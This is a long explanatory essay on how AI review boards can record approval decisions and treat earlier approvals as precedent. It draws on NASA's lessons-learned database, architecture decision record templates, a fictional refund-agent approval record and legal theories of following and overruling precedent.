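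The effects are smaller than these percentages suggest. A paramedic with 50% more experience saved only about 40 seconds per call. A company can lose most of its experience, as the model defines it, and still get patients to the hospital nearly as fast.

David and Brachet also explain why an organization can't judge its losses from its turnover rate. If one company loses a veteran and another loses a recent hire, both report one departure. In their data, hiring and departure rates had no clear effect on performance once they compared each area with itself over time, although losing experienced people clearly affected it. A review board should therefore count the cases a departing member worked on, especially difficult ones that nobody else was present for.

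Some evidence comes from offices too. According to *Organizational Memory Loss*, a 2025 study in the Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory found that turnover significantly disrupted federal IT projects at 94 US agencies, which have plenty of files.

Prominent people also left AI companies in 2026. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October, Digital Market Reports wrote that month. OpenAI still has the reports, but whether his successors know which arguments he considered and dropped depends on what he wrote down elsewhere and whom he talked to.

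David and Brachet suggest that failing to record experience makes both kinds of loss worse, since people who stay can't refresh their memories and newcomers have nothing to read. This is plausible, but it assumes that people will read the records.

### NASA's unread lessons

NASA started its Lessons Learned Information System as a paper system in 1992 and put it online in 1994. Project managers were supposed to consult it for other projects' successes and failures and to add their own. After NASA lost two Mars spacecraft in 1999, Congress asked its audit office, the GAO, whether NASA was learning from its past.

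NASA mostly wasn't passing on lessons through its database. GAO sent a survey to all 192 of the agency's program and project managers. GAO's *NASA* (2002) found that 27% of managers did not know the system existed, and 58% said NASA's processes did not let them find the right lesson at the right time. Nextgov (2001) reported that only 17.5% of those who answered had ever applied a lesson from the system.

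Managers complained about NASA's Lessons Learned Information System, which held more than 900 lessons on all sorts of topics. One official said it took about two weeks to go through them. NASA kept accepted entries indefinitely and never checked whether they were still current. Managers also hesitated to write down their mistakes because they feared looking like bad managers. In October 2002 NASA added an entry about the shortage of entries, titled *Lessons Learned Not Being Inputted Into Lessons Learned Information System (LLIS) Database*.

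Ten years later, little had improved. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012) surveyed the managers of 28 recent projects. Sixteen had used the system, twelve had contributed to it, and six thought it was useful. One manager found nothing helpful in it, "but we were able to say that we had checked this box."

NASA had also weakened its own rules. In 2002 and 2005 it required managers to submit lessons throughout a project, for example at major milestones. From 2007 it required lessons only at the end, when the people who had made the early decisions might have left. A lack of money did not seem to be the main problem. Over three years the Jet Propulsion Laboratory received $70,000 for this work and contributed 35 lessons, while the Glenn Research Center received about $470,000 and contributed five, although some of Glenn's money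 paid for work for the whole agency.

These surveys measured whether people used the database, but not whether using it would have improved missions. Managers told the GAO that they learned mainly from project reviews, briefings and informal talks with colleagues. But they knew much less about lessons from other NASA centers than about those from their own, as one would expect if knowledge spreads mostly by conversation. A company with several review boards would have the same difficulty sharing lessons among them.

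An order to consult the archive is clearly not enough, since NASA's managers already had such an order. They would have had more reason to obey it if the system had shown them three relevant cases when they had a decision to make, instead of 900 entries to search.

### What a file can hold

A file can hold the version that reviewers tested, the test results, the outcome and the conditions. It can also hold the reasons, provided that somebody writes them down while they are fresh. (The next section covers what a good record contains.)

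The car suppliers' experience suggests going further and building a lesson into the tools people use. Suppose a board learns that it must ask where a product stores prompts. It could write a memo, or it could change the intake form so that nobody can submit a request without answering. The form will outlast the memo, but it should link to the original case so that the next person to shorten it knows what the question is for.

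Some knowledge is hard to write down. Experienced reviewers can often tell when a vendor is avoiding a question, and they remember how close a vote was and which argument nearly changed it. People usually learn this by working together. When the GAO asked NASA's managers how to improve learning, their first choice was mentoring. On a review board, a new member could spend a month or two deciding cases alongside the person she is replacing, or a reviewer who has been away could be paired with one who hasn't.

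A board can also check what its files are missing. It could give a new reviewer an old approval record and ask her to explain the decision and say what change in the facts would have reversed it. Someone who took part in the decision would then check her answers. If she gets the outcome right but the reasons wrong, the reasons missing from the record exist only in that colleague's memory, and the board still has time to add them to the file.

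### When forgetting helps

Some knowledge is worth forgetting. Martin de Holan and Phillips write in MIT Sloan Management Review that companies wanting to change often have to forget old knowledge "that traps them in the past", as well as bad habits learned from partners.

Changes in the product are one reason organizations lose knowledge. When Lockheed introduced a shorter version of the L-1011, built in the same plants, Benkard estimated that only about 70% of the production tasks overlapped with the older versions. The first plane of the new type took roughly 25% more labor than an old one would have. Reviewers who have spent three years on chatbots probably know a good deal that applies to agents, but they are likely to overestimate how much. David and Brachet argue that losing veterans does less harm when technology changes quickly, because part of what they knew was already out of date.

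An archive keeps outdated lessons that people would forget without trying. A search for "facial recognition" will return a refusal from 2018 as readily as an approval from last week, and a reviewing model that receives both may give them equal weight. NASA's practice of keeping every entry forever, with no check on whether it still applied, is therefore risky for a system that people do use.

The board should keep old approvals that reviewers no longer follow, because an investigator needs them to tell whether reviewers have become stricter. The board can mark these decisions as superseded, as software teams do with their old design records. It should also record who decided to supersede each one and why, since a company under pressure to launch may find it convenient to disregard an earlier refusal.

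## Writing the approval record

Programmers often have the same problem as the bank. Someone joins a project, finds an odd choice of database and can't ask about it because the person who chose it has left. As Michael Nygard explained in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), the newcomer can accept the choice blindly, although the reason for it may no longer apply, or reverse it blindly and perhaps break something. Nygard proposed the *architecture decision record*, a short text file about a single design choice. A review board can start with this format but has to add several fields.

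### Nygard's format

Each record has a number, a title and four parts:

- *Context:* the facts and pressures the team faced, in neutral language, including pressures that conflict.
- *Decision:* what the team will do about them, in full sentences that start with "We will".
- *Status:* "proposed" while people are still discussing the decision, then "accepted". If a later record changes or reverses it, the team writes "deprecated" or "superseded" and names the replacement.
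- *Consequences:* everything the team expects to follow from the decision, including the bad effects.

Nygard wanted a record to fit on one or two pages because he thought nobody reads large documents or keeps them up to date. He had little evidence at the time. His company had used the format on a few projects for about three months, and the six to ten developers who passed through those projects all said they appreciated the context.

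Once a team has accepted a record, nobody should reopen or change it, according to *Architecture Decision Record* (2026), a guide on the programmer Martin Fowler's website. If the decision changes, the team writes a new record, links the two, and updates only the status of the old one. Readers can then see which decision was in force on any date. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes the same rule for records that software writes about AI agents' actions.

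Review boards need this rule at least as much as programmers do. If the bank's board had edited its March approval after the complaint about automated advice, it would look to an investigator as if the board had always read the policy the new way.

### Longer and shorter templates

Nygard's format has no separate place for the options a team rejected or the names of the people who decided. Some other templates do. Nogueira, Silva and Conte (2026), in *One Size Fits All?*, compared five templates, and two of the researchers scored each for how easy it was to understand, use and adopt:

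| Template | Year | Length | Main feature | Score (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tyree and Akerman | 2005 | 1–2 pages | Detailed reasons and implications | 0.761 |
| Nygard | 2011 | 3–5 short paragraphs | Minimal entries in a numbered log | 0.868 |
| arc42 | 2012 | Many sections | Decisions as part of a full description of a system | 0.370 |
| Y-statement | 2013 | One sentence | A quick summary | 0.779 |
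| MADR | 2018 | One structured page | Options with their pros and cons | 0.900 |

The low score for arc42 mostly reflects the time it takes to fill in. For single decisions, arc42 itself suggests Nygard's structure.

A review board can borrow the most from MADR (Markdown Architectural Decision Records). ZIO (2022) explains its fields in *The Markdown ADR (MADR) Template Explained and Distilled*. Writers list the decision-makers separately from the people they consulted, and state the outcome as the chosen option followed by "because" and the reason. They can also add how confident they are, how someone will check that the team carried out the decision, and when to revisit it. ZIO warns against unhelpful "pseudo-alternatives". For a review board, an example would be listing approval with no safeguards as the only alternative.

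Nogueira and colleagues then tested the two winning templates with 33 software engineering students. Each student wrote up two decisions a week apart, one with each template, and about half started with Nygard's. This time Nygard's template had the higher median score, about 0.8 against 0.7 for MADR (p = 0.002).

The scoring favors templates that are easy to fill in. Half of the score came from how fast the students finished, how often they looked at the instructions and how objective they found the template. Another 35% came from whether they would recommend it. Nobody tested whether someone else could understand the decision a year later, which is what a review board needs to know. Many students commented that MADR explained the reasons better and was less ambiguous, and one would choose it for large projects or presentations to leadership. A board could reasonably use a few lines for routine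 approvals and the longer MADR form for close votes and new kinds of product.

### What to add for AI approvals

Approval records need two fields that design records usually lack. A *factor* is a recorded fact about a case that counts for or against approval. The *deciding reason* is the part of the board's reasoning that was needed for the outcome, and so governs later cases.

| Field | What to write | What people can do with it later |
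|---|---|---|
| Request | What the product does, for whom, through which channel and up to what limit | See whether a new request is really the same |
| Reviewed versions | The exact model, its instructions, tools and settings | Check whether the approved version is the one now running |
| Policy | The version, the clause and how the board read it | Tell a new rule, or a new reading, from a change in the reviewers |
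| Evidence | Test designs, dates and results, plus anything nobody tested | Repeat the tests, or reopen the case if one was faulty |
| Factors | Facts for and against approval | Find cases with similar facts |
| Deciding reason | The reason the board needed for its outcome | Work out which later cases the decision governs |
| Conditions | What the team must do, and who checks | Find out whether the team did it |
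| Who decided | Names, votes and the version of any reviewing model | Ask them, or see whether outcomes changed when the people did |
| Dissent | Who disagreed and why | See how close the case was, and recognize an objection that later proves right |
| What would change the answer | Specific facts that would have led to a different decision | Notice when one of them occurs |
| Review date | When the board will look again | Find approvals that nobody has checked for years |
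| Status | In force or superseded, and whether it is a precedent | Avoid relying on a dead decision |

"Reviewed versions" has to be more precise than a product name, because a vendor can update a model without renaming it. *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (Sarker, 2026) proposes storing the versions of the model, prompt, policy and workflow together. Sarker also includes what happened after the decision, which a board would have to add later as a dated note. Nobody has tried the scheme in a real organization yet.

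*Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) contains a sample record from equipment maintenance. In it, a human reviewer rejects an argument that a faulty sensor caused the problem, adds that replacing the sensor didn't help, and authorizes a different diagnosis. The record refers to a snapshot of the evidence and to the version of the glossary that defined the terms. A review board could use a glossary in the same way to fix the meaning of words such as "automated".

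In the sample, the reviewer has authorized the diagnosis, but its status as a precedent is still pending. Separating the two is useful because a board may have to decide an urgent case without wanting that decision to bind everyone afterward.

### AR-014, a complete example

The following record is fictional. It comes from the three-person review board of an online shop.

| Field | AR-014: Support agent that issues small refunds |
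|---|---|
| Request | An AI agent answers support requests and issues refunds of up to $50 to logged-in customers through a web form. |
| Reviewed versions | Model: Larkspur 2.1. Instructions: version 7. Tools: order lookup and refunds. |
| Policy | AI Use Policy 2.0, section 4: "An AI system may spend company money only where the risk is acceptable." The board read "acceptable" as including mistakes that staff can undo. |
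| Evidence | On September 7, 2026, testers made 500 requests. In 100 of them the tester was owed nothing, and the agent paid 4 of those. Staff cancelled all 4 payments. The log contained every action. Not tested: requests in languages other than English. |
| Factors for | Refunds are reversible. The system logs every action. |
| Factors against | The agent reads personal data (names, addresses and past orders). |
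| Decision | The board approved the agent, with conditions, on September 14, 2026. |
| Deciding reason | Refunds are reversible, so staff can undo the agent's mistakes. |
| Conditions | (1) Refunds stay pending for three days, and support staff check them every day. (2) The support manager reports wrongful refunds to the board each month. |
| Who decided | For: R. Holm (support), T. Adeyemi (security). Against: J. Marsh (privacy). No reviewing model took part. |
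| Dissent | Marsh thought the agent needed only the order number and the amount, and would have approved a version that could not read addresses. |
| What would change the answer | If staff could no longer cancel refunds, the board would refuse. If more than 1 in 100 refunds in a month were wrongful, it would look again. |
| Review date | March 14, 2027 |
| Status | In force. Precedent. |

The chair can find the deciding reason by asking, for each factor in favor, whether the majority would still have approved without it. Holm and Adeyemi would have approved an agent with a less complete log, since staff can see refunds in the payment system anyway, but not one whose refunds could not be reversed.

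The deciding reason depends on the first condition. If staff stopped checking refunds, or checked them only weekly, most mistakes would become permanent after three days. The words "refunds are reversible" would still be in the file, and a later board might rely on them. Whoever writes the record should therefore look for conditions that keep the deciding reason true, and whoever checks the conditions should start with those.

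The web form is part of the request but not one of the factors. A reviewer who later gets a request for the same agent on the telephone can see that nobody counted the form for or against approval. (The next section covers what she should do about it.)

### Will anyone keep writing them?

*Using Architecture Decision Records in Open Source Projects* (Buchgeher, Schöberl and colleagues, 2023) found 921 repositories, or project folders, with at least one decision record on the code-hosting site GitHub. About half of them had only one to five. The researchers think many teams tried the idea without really adopting it, although some of these projects may have been small or new. Where teams used records more systematically, two or more people wrote them over a longer period, so a board should probably not leave the job to one keen member.

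Writing a record takes the writer's time today, while most of the benefit goes to someone else years later. The benefit is also hard to demonstrate. In *Architecture Decision Records*, de Santana Junior, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 921 repositories and found mostly small correlations between the records and measures of project quality, such as how quickly teams resolved issues.

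The case for records rests more on people's accounts of working with and without them. Runde and Keeling, who worked on IBM's Watson software, describe a team without good records. Runde spent his first two months on the team going through requirements and chasing colleagues by chat, email and phone to learn what the team could build.

*Architecture Decision Records in Practice* (Ahmeti, Linder et al., 2024) followed two teams at a Swedish engineering company for three months as they started using records. Beforehand, five of six survey respondents said the teams wrote decisions down only rarely or occasionally. Afterward, the teams cooperated better and relied less on individual memory. They still had trouble documenting decisions that affected several parts of the system, and how useful they found a record depended heavily on where they stored it. These results are encouraging, but three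 months is too short to tell whether these teams would also have given up on records.

A board can reduce the work by copying the request, versions and test results from the application form. Members then write only the factors, the deciding reason, any dissent and what would change the answer. If this takes fifteen minutes per case, a board with ten cases a month needs two and a half hours a month. A company with 30,000 reviews a year would need 7,500 hours, or about four full-time employees. A large company could afford that, but its reviewers would have NASA's problem of too many entries to search. It makes more sense to keep a few automatically generated lines for most reviews and write a full record only when a decision settles a new question.

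Teams also lose finished records. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (Su, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) looked for 1,235 records from the GitHub collection and found only 980 at the same address. Teams had moved, renamed or deleted the rest. A board should therefore refer to old cases by number and keep a copy of the evidence with the record, because a link to a test report may stop working.

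### Reasons written after the decision

Of 5,800 records that de Santana Junior and colleagues examined, about 63% were marked "accepted" when the file was created. The researchers take this to mean that the writers bypassed the deliberation the records are supposed to capture. That may be too harsh, because a team can argue in a meeting and open the file once it agrees. But a later reader can't tell whether the reasons in the file led to the decision or someone thought of them afterward to justify it.

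Some programmers defend tidied-up accounts. The software project Winery explains its choice of template in *Use Markdown Architectural Decision Records* and refers readers to *A rational design process: How and why to fake it*. That paper argues that nobody designs software in a neat, logical order, but that people should write the documentation as if they had, because that makes it easier to follow.

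A reason tidied up after the decision can work quite well as a precedent if the board is willing to follow it in later cases. On many appeal courts, the judges also vote before one of them writes the opinion.

The same reason could mislead someone looking for drift. Suppose the shop's board really approved AR-014 because the support team was short of staff, and Holm thought of reversibility only while writing the record. A year later the support team is fully staffed, and the board refuses a similar agent. An investigator who trusted the record would conclude that the members had become less tolerant of reversible mistakes, when they had never cared much about reversibility.

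To reduce this risk, the chair can open the record as "proposed" before the meeting and ask each member to write down a vote and a main reason before the discussion starts. Members who change their minds add a second line and leave the first in place. Reasons that members think of later go in a dated note. People don't always know their own reasons, so the record will still be incomplete, but it will show which reasons came first.

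### Records drafted by language models

A language model could do much of the writing. Gupta, Feitosa and Dhar (2026), in *Context Matters*, tested this on more than 4,500 records from 750 of the GitHub repositories. They gave four models a record's title and asked them to write the rest, sometimes adding earlier records from the same project. Then they compared the drafts with what people had written.

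Given only a title, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about 1,120 tokens (words or pieces of words) per record, roughly twice the human average of 530. When also given the project's last three records, it wrote about 680, and its drafts were closer to the human versions on every measure. Three to five earlier records worked about as well as the project's whole history, and the most recent records worked about as well as the most similar ones. Gemma 3, a model small enough to run on a company's own computers, did better with three earlier records than Gemini did with none.

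These measures capture how closely a draft resembles the human version, which Gupta and colleagues point out is different from quality. For approvals, the more basic problem is that the models had no access to the discussion. Given the title of AR-014 and the board's last three records, a model could write a believable deciding reason, but that reason would be a guess. The models in the study date from 2025, and current ones would surely write better drafts, but they still couldn't include an argument that someone made aloud and nobody wrote down.

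A guessed reason is worse than a blank in an archive meant to reveal drift, because it can hide changes in the board's thinking. A model that fills in reasons by imitating recent records will keep producing the board's usual ones, so the board will look consistent even while its members are changing their minds.

The model can safely fill in versions, test results and conditions if it has the documents and someone checks its work. A member who was at the meeting should write the deciding reason without first seeing a suggestion. The member can then use the model to generate difficult questions about that reason, such as whether it would also justify refunds of $5,000. The record should also identify the model and the parts it drafted.

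### Candid records and lawsuits

Lawyers may object that a list of factors against approval, with a dissent attached, would help anyone who wants to sue. The worry is reasonable, because courts can order companies to hand over internal documents, and AR-014 shows that the shop knew its agent sometimes paid people who were owed nothing.

But vague records would not solve the problem, because board members also discuss the same risks by email and chat, usually less carefully, and a court can ask for those messages too. A company that can't say why it approved something will also find it harder to show that it took reasonable care. AR-014 is fairly good evidence of care, because the board measured the error rate, limited the loss and had staff check every refund. If the shop had then ignored those conditions, the record would look very bad, but the shop would deserve most of the resulting blame.

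Writers can lower the risk without hiding their reasons by sticking to facts and, for each factor against approval, adding what the board did about it or why it accepted the risk. AR-014 falls short because nobody recorded why the majority accepted the agent's access to addresses. Legal advice belongs in a separate document, since a business record doesn't usually become confidential just because a lawyer has read it. The rules differ between countries, so a company should ask its own lawyers before writing the first record.

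Sarker adds that such records can leak confidential data. Everyone who consults AR-014 needs to know that testers fooled the agent four times, but very few need to know how they did it.

### Finding missing records

Even a board that writes excellent records could leave some decisions unrecorded. One way to prevent this is to let nothing go ahead until its record is stored. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested this rule on a program that decides whether an AI agent may take an action, such as sending an email. The program saves each decision in a database before it answers the agent. If it can't save the decision, it returns an error, and an agent in strict mode then does nothing.

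Shaw tested 13 faults that crashed, froze, slowed or filled up parts of the system. The tests included five runs of each fault and five runs without a fault. The agents' side sent 155,946 requests and received 125,112 decisions, all of which were in the database. Shaw then let the database confirm each entry slightly before writing it to disk, and seven decisions disappeared over five crashes. The entries formed a chain designed to expose tampering, but the chain still passed its checks because the missing entries were the newest.

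To provide this guarantee, the server spent about 45% of its time per decision saving the record when the system wasn't busy. One customer organization could get about 58 decisions a second before delays became a problem. During most faults the program refused nearly all requests, so agents in strict mode would have had to wait until it recovered. Shaw ran all of this on one laptop and built both the system and the checker, so the figures are weak evidence of how a larger installation would perform.

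A board that decides ten cases a month doesn't need to worry about server time. For the shop, the rule would mean that nobody can switch on a product until its approval record is in the archive, so a launch could be delayed if Holm went on vacation with the record half finished. Shaw's program also has a looser mode, in which the agent goes ahead but marks its action as having no recorded decision. A board could do the same in emergencies, with a numbered entry and a deadline for the missing record.

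Shaw's test shows that no decision was missing, but it doesn't show that every field contains something useful. A form can reject an empty "deciding reason" box but still accept "risk is acceptable". Strict forms may make things worse if they push people to write something when they don't know the answer. *AIREP* (2026), a proposed format for records of AI decisions, keeps missing evidence visible and never counts it as a pass. The line "Not tested" in AR-014 follows the same idea, and the board can still decide whether to go ahead.

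Shaw also found 287 decisions in the database that had never reached the agent. Similarly, a team may win approval and then drop the project. The launch date therefore needs its own entry, or the archive will fill up with products that appear trouble-free only because nobody used them.

Numbering the records helps expose deletions. If AR-013 and AR-015 exist but AR-014 is missing, someone can ask what happened to it. But there is no gap in the numbers if the latest record disappears or a team launches something without asking the board. To find those cases, an auditor has to start outside the archive, for example with the company's list of running products or its bills from AI vendors, and look for an approval record for each item.

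## Following, distinguishing and overruling an earlier approval

Suppose the online shop's support team wants the refund agent from AR-014 to also answer the phone. The model, the tools and the $50 limit stay the same. But callers haven't logged in, so the agent will ask for a name and an order number instead. The board has to decide whether its September approval also applies to phone calls.

### How a court uses a past case

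The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides a full judgment into five parts: the facts, the disputed question of law, the reasoning, the ruling on that question, and the result for the two sides. Lawyers call the ruling the *ratio decidendi*, and it corresponds roughly to the deciding reason in an approval record. Later courts have to address the ruling, but they may ignore the judge's other remarks, or *obiter dicta*, although they often find them useful.

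AR-014 has no entry for the disputed question, which was presumably whether an agent may spend the shop's money if it sometimes pays people who are owed nothing. Boards should write the question down, because the deciding reason is an answer to it and is easy to misread without it.

Most court cases create no precedent, because the two sides agree about the law and disagree only about what happened. Most approvals are similar. If the policy clearly allows any product that passes a test, and a product passes, the record of its approval is useful evidence but sets no precedent for later reviewers to follow.

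In AR-014, the board also said it would "look again" if more than 1 in 100 refunds in a month were wrongful. It didn't need that figure to reach its decision, so a later board could choose another one for a different product. Marsh's dissent doesn't bind anyone either.

The hardest step is judging how general the deciding reason is. In a British case from 1932, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it, and the court held that the manufacturer could be liable to her even without a contract between them. The ruling might have covered drinks, anything people consume, or any article that can injure someone if its maker is careless. AR-014 could likewise cover refunds, payments, or any action that staff can undo. The broadest reading would let an agent delete the shop's files as long as there was a backup. Judges settle such questions by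 reading the judgment as a whole. The policy clause in AR-014 concerns spending company money, so "payments" is the most natural reading.

If the new case falls within the deciding reason, the court must follow the precedent or distinguish it, unless it has the power to overrule. If the court distinguishes the precedent, its new ruling must keep the facts that mattered in the old case, add at least one more, and still produce the old result on the old facts.

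The shop's board could refuse the telephone agent because the agent can't tell who is calling, even though refunds are reversible. That refusal would be consistent with the approval in AR-014, where customers had logged in. The board could not refuse merely because the agent reads personal data, since that would imply it was wrong to approve the agent in AR-014, which read the same data.

These limits don't rule out silly distinctions. *Reasoning by Precedent* (Stevens, 2018) imagines a parent who rewards one child for cleaning her room and punishes the other, and claims to be consistent because one of them is missing a tooth. Reviewers should therefore have to write down why a difference matters. The shop's board can do that easily. Someone who finds a receipt in the trash could call and get the agent to read out the customer's address, and staff can't take that back the way they can cancel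 a refund.

### Which reviewers bind which

Lower courts must follow higher ones. American federal trial judges follow the court of appeals for their region, and the English Court of Appeal follows the UK Supreme Court. Most appeal courts also follow their own earlier decisions unless they have a strong reason to overrule them. Higher courts don't have to follow lower ones, and American appeal courts in different regions don't have to follow each other.

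A company with several product boards and one appeal panel could copy this:

| Who made the earlier decision | Who has the new case | What the later reviewers may do |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal panel | A product board | Follow or distinguish |
| A product board | The same board | Follow, distinguish, or ask the appeal panel to overrule |
| A product board | Another product board | Treat it as advice, and send any conflict to the appeal panel |
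| A product board | Appeal panel | Follow, distinguish or overrule |
| Appeal panel | Appeal panel | Normally follow, but overrule if the decision fails the tests described below |

A small organization like the shop can use its owner and one outsider as the appeal panel.

Even the lowest court may distinguish a decision of the highest court, and so narrow a ruling it has no authority to overrule. A product board under pressure to launch could narrow every inconvenient refusal in the same way. The appeal panel should therefore read every decision in which a board distinguished a refusal to approve something, and a sample of the boards' other decisions.

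### What exactly binds

Philosophers of law disagree about which part of a precedent binds later courts, and the shop's board would treat the telephone request differently depending on which theory it followed.

Joseph Raz, Neil MacCormick, Frederick Schauer and Larry Alexander have all argued that a precedent lays down a rule. AR-014's rule would be that an agent may make payments if staff can undo its mistakes. Telephone refunds fit the rule, so the board should approve them. Alexander and his co-author Emily Sherwin hold the strictest version and would abolish distinguishing, so the board would have to approve the telephone agent or get AR-014 overruled. Raz would let a later court add an exception, but only one that the earlier court would have made. The board would then ask whether Holm and Adeyemi would have insisted on a login. Rules are easy to apply and their results are easy to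 predict, but whoever wrote this one did not have telephone refunds in mind.

Arthur Goodhart argued in 1930 that a precedent binds only through the facts that were necessary for its outcome, whatever the judge wrote about them. On this view, AR-014 commits the board to approving small, reversible refunds for people who have logged in. It doesn't cover the telephone agent, so the board can decide that case afresh. But nobody can identify the necessary facts without relying on the board's reasons. A reviewer who wanted to refuse the next web agent could claim that the $50 limit, the three-day delay or even the September date was necessary.

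Stephen Perry and Michael Moore hold that a decision binds later ones through its justification, meaning the principles behind it. AR-014 rests on the idea that staff should be able to undo an agent's mistakes. The same idea counts against approval for the telephone, because nobody can undo the disclosure of an address. This view explains distinguishing well, but it implies that justifications also bind in cases far outside the original ruling, and courts don't treat them that way.

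Grant Lamond argues that later courts must treat the earlier court as having correctly balanced the reasons in front of it. In AR-014, reversibility outweighed the agent's access to personal data. The board has to accept that and ask whether the missing login is serious enough to change the result. It probably is, since it makes the access to personal data more dangerous. The board could refuse, or approve a version that can't see addresses, which is what Marsh originally wanted. John Horty and Trevor Bench-Capon have turned this theory into a formal model, which the next section uses.

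Edward Levi, Gerald Postema and Lloyd Weinreb think precedent works by analogy, with a later judge comparing the two cases directly rather than first extracting a rule. Suppose the shop had also refused, in AR-009, a telephone assistant that told callers where their parcels were going. The new request would resemble AR-014 because it involves refunds, and AR-009 because a stranger could obtain a customer's details. Which resemblance matters depends on the question. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, knives are like guns if the subject is weapons, and like teaspoons if it is cutlery. Weinreb thinks experienced judges recognize the important similarities by a kind of trained intuition, but Stevens points out that the intuition could equally come from a judge's biases or mood. She still prefers theories that include analogy, because comparing two cases closely reveals the best argument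 for following the earlier one and possible reasons for distinguishing it.

Lamond's theory seems the best default for a review board. Approval records already list the factors for and against, and the theory prevents a new majority from reweighing them. Analogy is more useful for finding relevant earlier cases. Once a board has decided several similar cases the same way, it can replace them with a rule, and Alexander's approach then makes more sense.

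### Following a decision that seems wrong

Four arguments support following a precedent that looks like a mistake, and none of them works equally well for every AI approval.

Equal treatment does not justify repeating a mistaken AI approval, and it may require the board to correct the earlier one. If the board refuses a second team's tool because it stores prompts on an insecure server, and the first team's tool is still running on that server, the fair solution is to reopen the first approval. Courts can rarely reopen an earlier decision in this way, because that case is over.

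*Reliance* is a stronger argument, but it can be circular, because people are entitled to expect an institution to follow its past decisions only if it already has a practice of doing so. A supplier who sells a company stationery in January has no right to another order in June. A board can therefore control how much people rely on its approvals, for example by giving each one an end date or marking it as not a precedent. When it overrules an approval, it should give a team that spent three months building the approved product time to adapt, and clearly announce the change to teams that merely read about the approval.

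*Predictability* helps product teams plan, but it also lets them tailor what they write on the form to get approval. If everyone knows that reversibility was the deciding factor in AR-014, teams will soon describe every payment as reversible, and the board will have to check these claims.

*Saved effort* is one reason to follow earlier approvals. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote in 1921 that judges' work would become almost unbearable if every past decision could be reopened in every case, and a company with 30,000 reviews a year has the same problem. This is mainly a reason not to search past approvals for mistakes, because once a reviewer has found one, most of the work is done.

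A fifth argument is about pressure, and some evidence for it comes from inside an AI company. Karnofsky (2026), who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, describes in *responsible scaling policy v3* what happened after the company published a report on its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. When staff considered loosening a safeguard, someone would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. Karnofsky thinks this discouraged changes that would increase risk but still left staff some flexibility. A duty to follow a precedent or give a reason for departing from it should have much the same effect.

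Karnofsky's experience with a stricter commitment was worse. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed certain capability thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop or slow development. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked those capabilities. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls, but he has an obvious interest, since he was defending the rewrite. A board that can never overrule its precedents would face the same temptation to describe the facts of a new case so as to avoid the old rule. Doing so would ruin the archive as evidence about drift, so some power to overrule is worth having even if the board rarely uses it.

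### Should refusals bind more strongly than approvals?

A board could require only a written reason for departing from an earlier approval, but require the appeal panel's consent for departing from an earlier refusal. The main argument for treating them differently is that a wrongful approval can harm people who had no say in it, while a wrongful refusal usually loses the company some money and time. The law has similar tie-breakers, such as the rule that the defendant wins a criminal case when the arguments are evenly balanced.

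Refused teams, unlike approved ones, also have a reason to try again. If each panel has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous product, and a team submits it to five panels that decide independently, the chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A strong rule for following earlier refusals stops teams from resubmitting in search of a lenient panel.

Wrongful refusals, however, are much harder to discover than wrongful approvals. A bad product that goes ahead may cause an incident, which gives the board a reason to reconsider, but a good product that never launches produces no such evidence. If refusals also bind more strongly than approvals, the board will accumulate the mistakes it is least likely to notice. Early refusals often rest on ignorance. Google, for example, relaxed its ban on AI-drawn people once researchers had a test for photorealistic faces. A refusal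 can itself be dangerous if the product was a safety tool, or if employees respond by using something that nobody reviewed.

The asymmetry is worthwhile for severe, hard-to-reverse harm, provided that refusals expire. A refusal could bind strongly for a year, after which the board would need current evidence to renew it. New test results should always be enough to get an earlier hearing. There is little reason to treat approvals and refusals differently for a tool that drafts marketing emails.

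### The tests for overruling

From 1898 the House of Lords considered itself unable to overrule its own decisions, so only Parliament could correct its mistakes. In July 1966 the Lord Chancellor ended this rule by reading out a Practice Statement. The judges would still treat their earlier decisions as "normally binding", but would depart from one "when it appears right to do so". They would bear in mind the danger of upsetting contracts, property settlements and tax arrangements that people had already made, and the special need for certainty in criminal law. The change applied only to the House of Lords.

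The judges rarely overruled their own earlier decisions, but sometimes did so quickly. In 1985 they held that a woman who bought a video recorder, wrongly believing it was stolen, had not committed a criminal attempt. A year later they overruled that decision in Shivpuri, the case of a man who thought he was smuggling drugs but was carrying a harmless powder. Lord Bridge, who had been in the 1985 majority, admitted the error and thought it best to correct it soon. He also couldn't see how anyone could have relied on the earlier ruling in the belief that they were acting innocently.

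The US Supreme Court considers a longer list of factors, which varies somewhat from case to case. In *Dobbs* (2022), which overruled the decisions that had established a constitutional right to abortion, the majority discussed five: how serious the error was, how well the earlier court had reasoned, whether lower courts could apply its rule in practice, how the rule had affected other areas of law, and how much people had relied on it. In other cases, the Court has also considered whether the facts, or people's understanding of them, have changed.

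Such lists organize an argument but don't settle it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) quotes both sides in *Dobbs*. The majority called following precedent a "norm but not an inexorable command", while the dissenters thought the majority had abandoned the principle altogether.

Even so, a review board would do well to answer these questions in writing:

1. Was the earlier decision wrong when the board made it, and how much harm could the mistake do?
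2. Did the board give good reasons at the time?
3. Can reviewers apply the decision without constant disputes about what it means?
4. What has changed since, in the technology, the evidence or the policy?
5. Who has relied on the decision, and what would a change cost them?

The board should need more than a "yes, it was wrong" to the first question before it overrules an earlier approval. If disagreement were enough, every change in the board's membership would reopen all its past approvals.

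### Two public reversals

Google and Anthropic have each publicly withdrawn an important safety promise. These were policy changes, similar to repealing a statute. But each promise had also worked like a precedent, because it settled a whole class of cases before reviewers saw them, so the questions above still apply.

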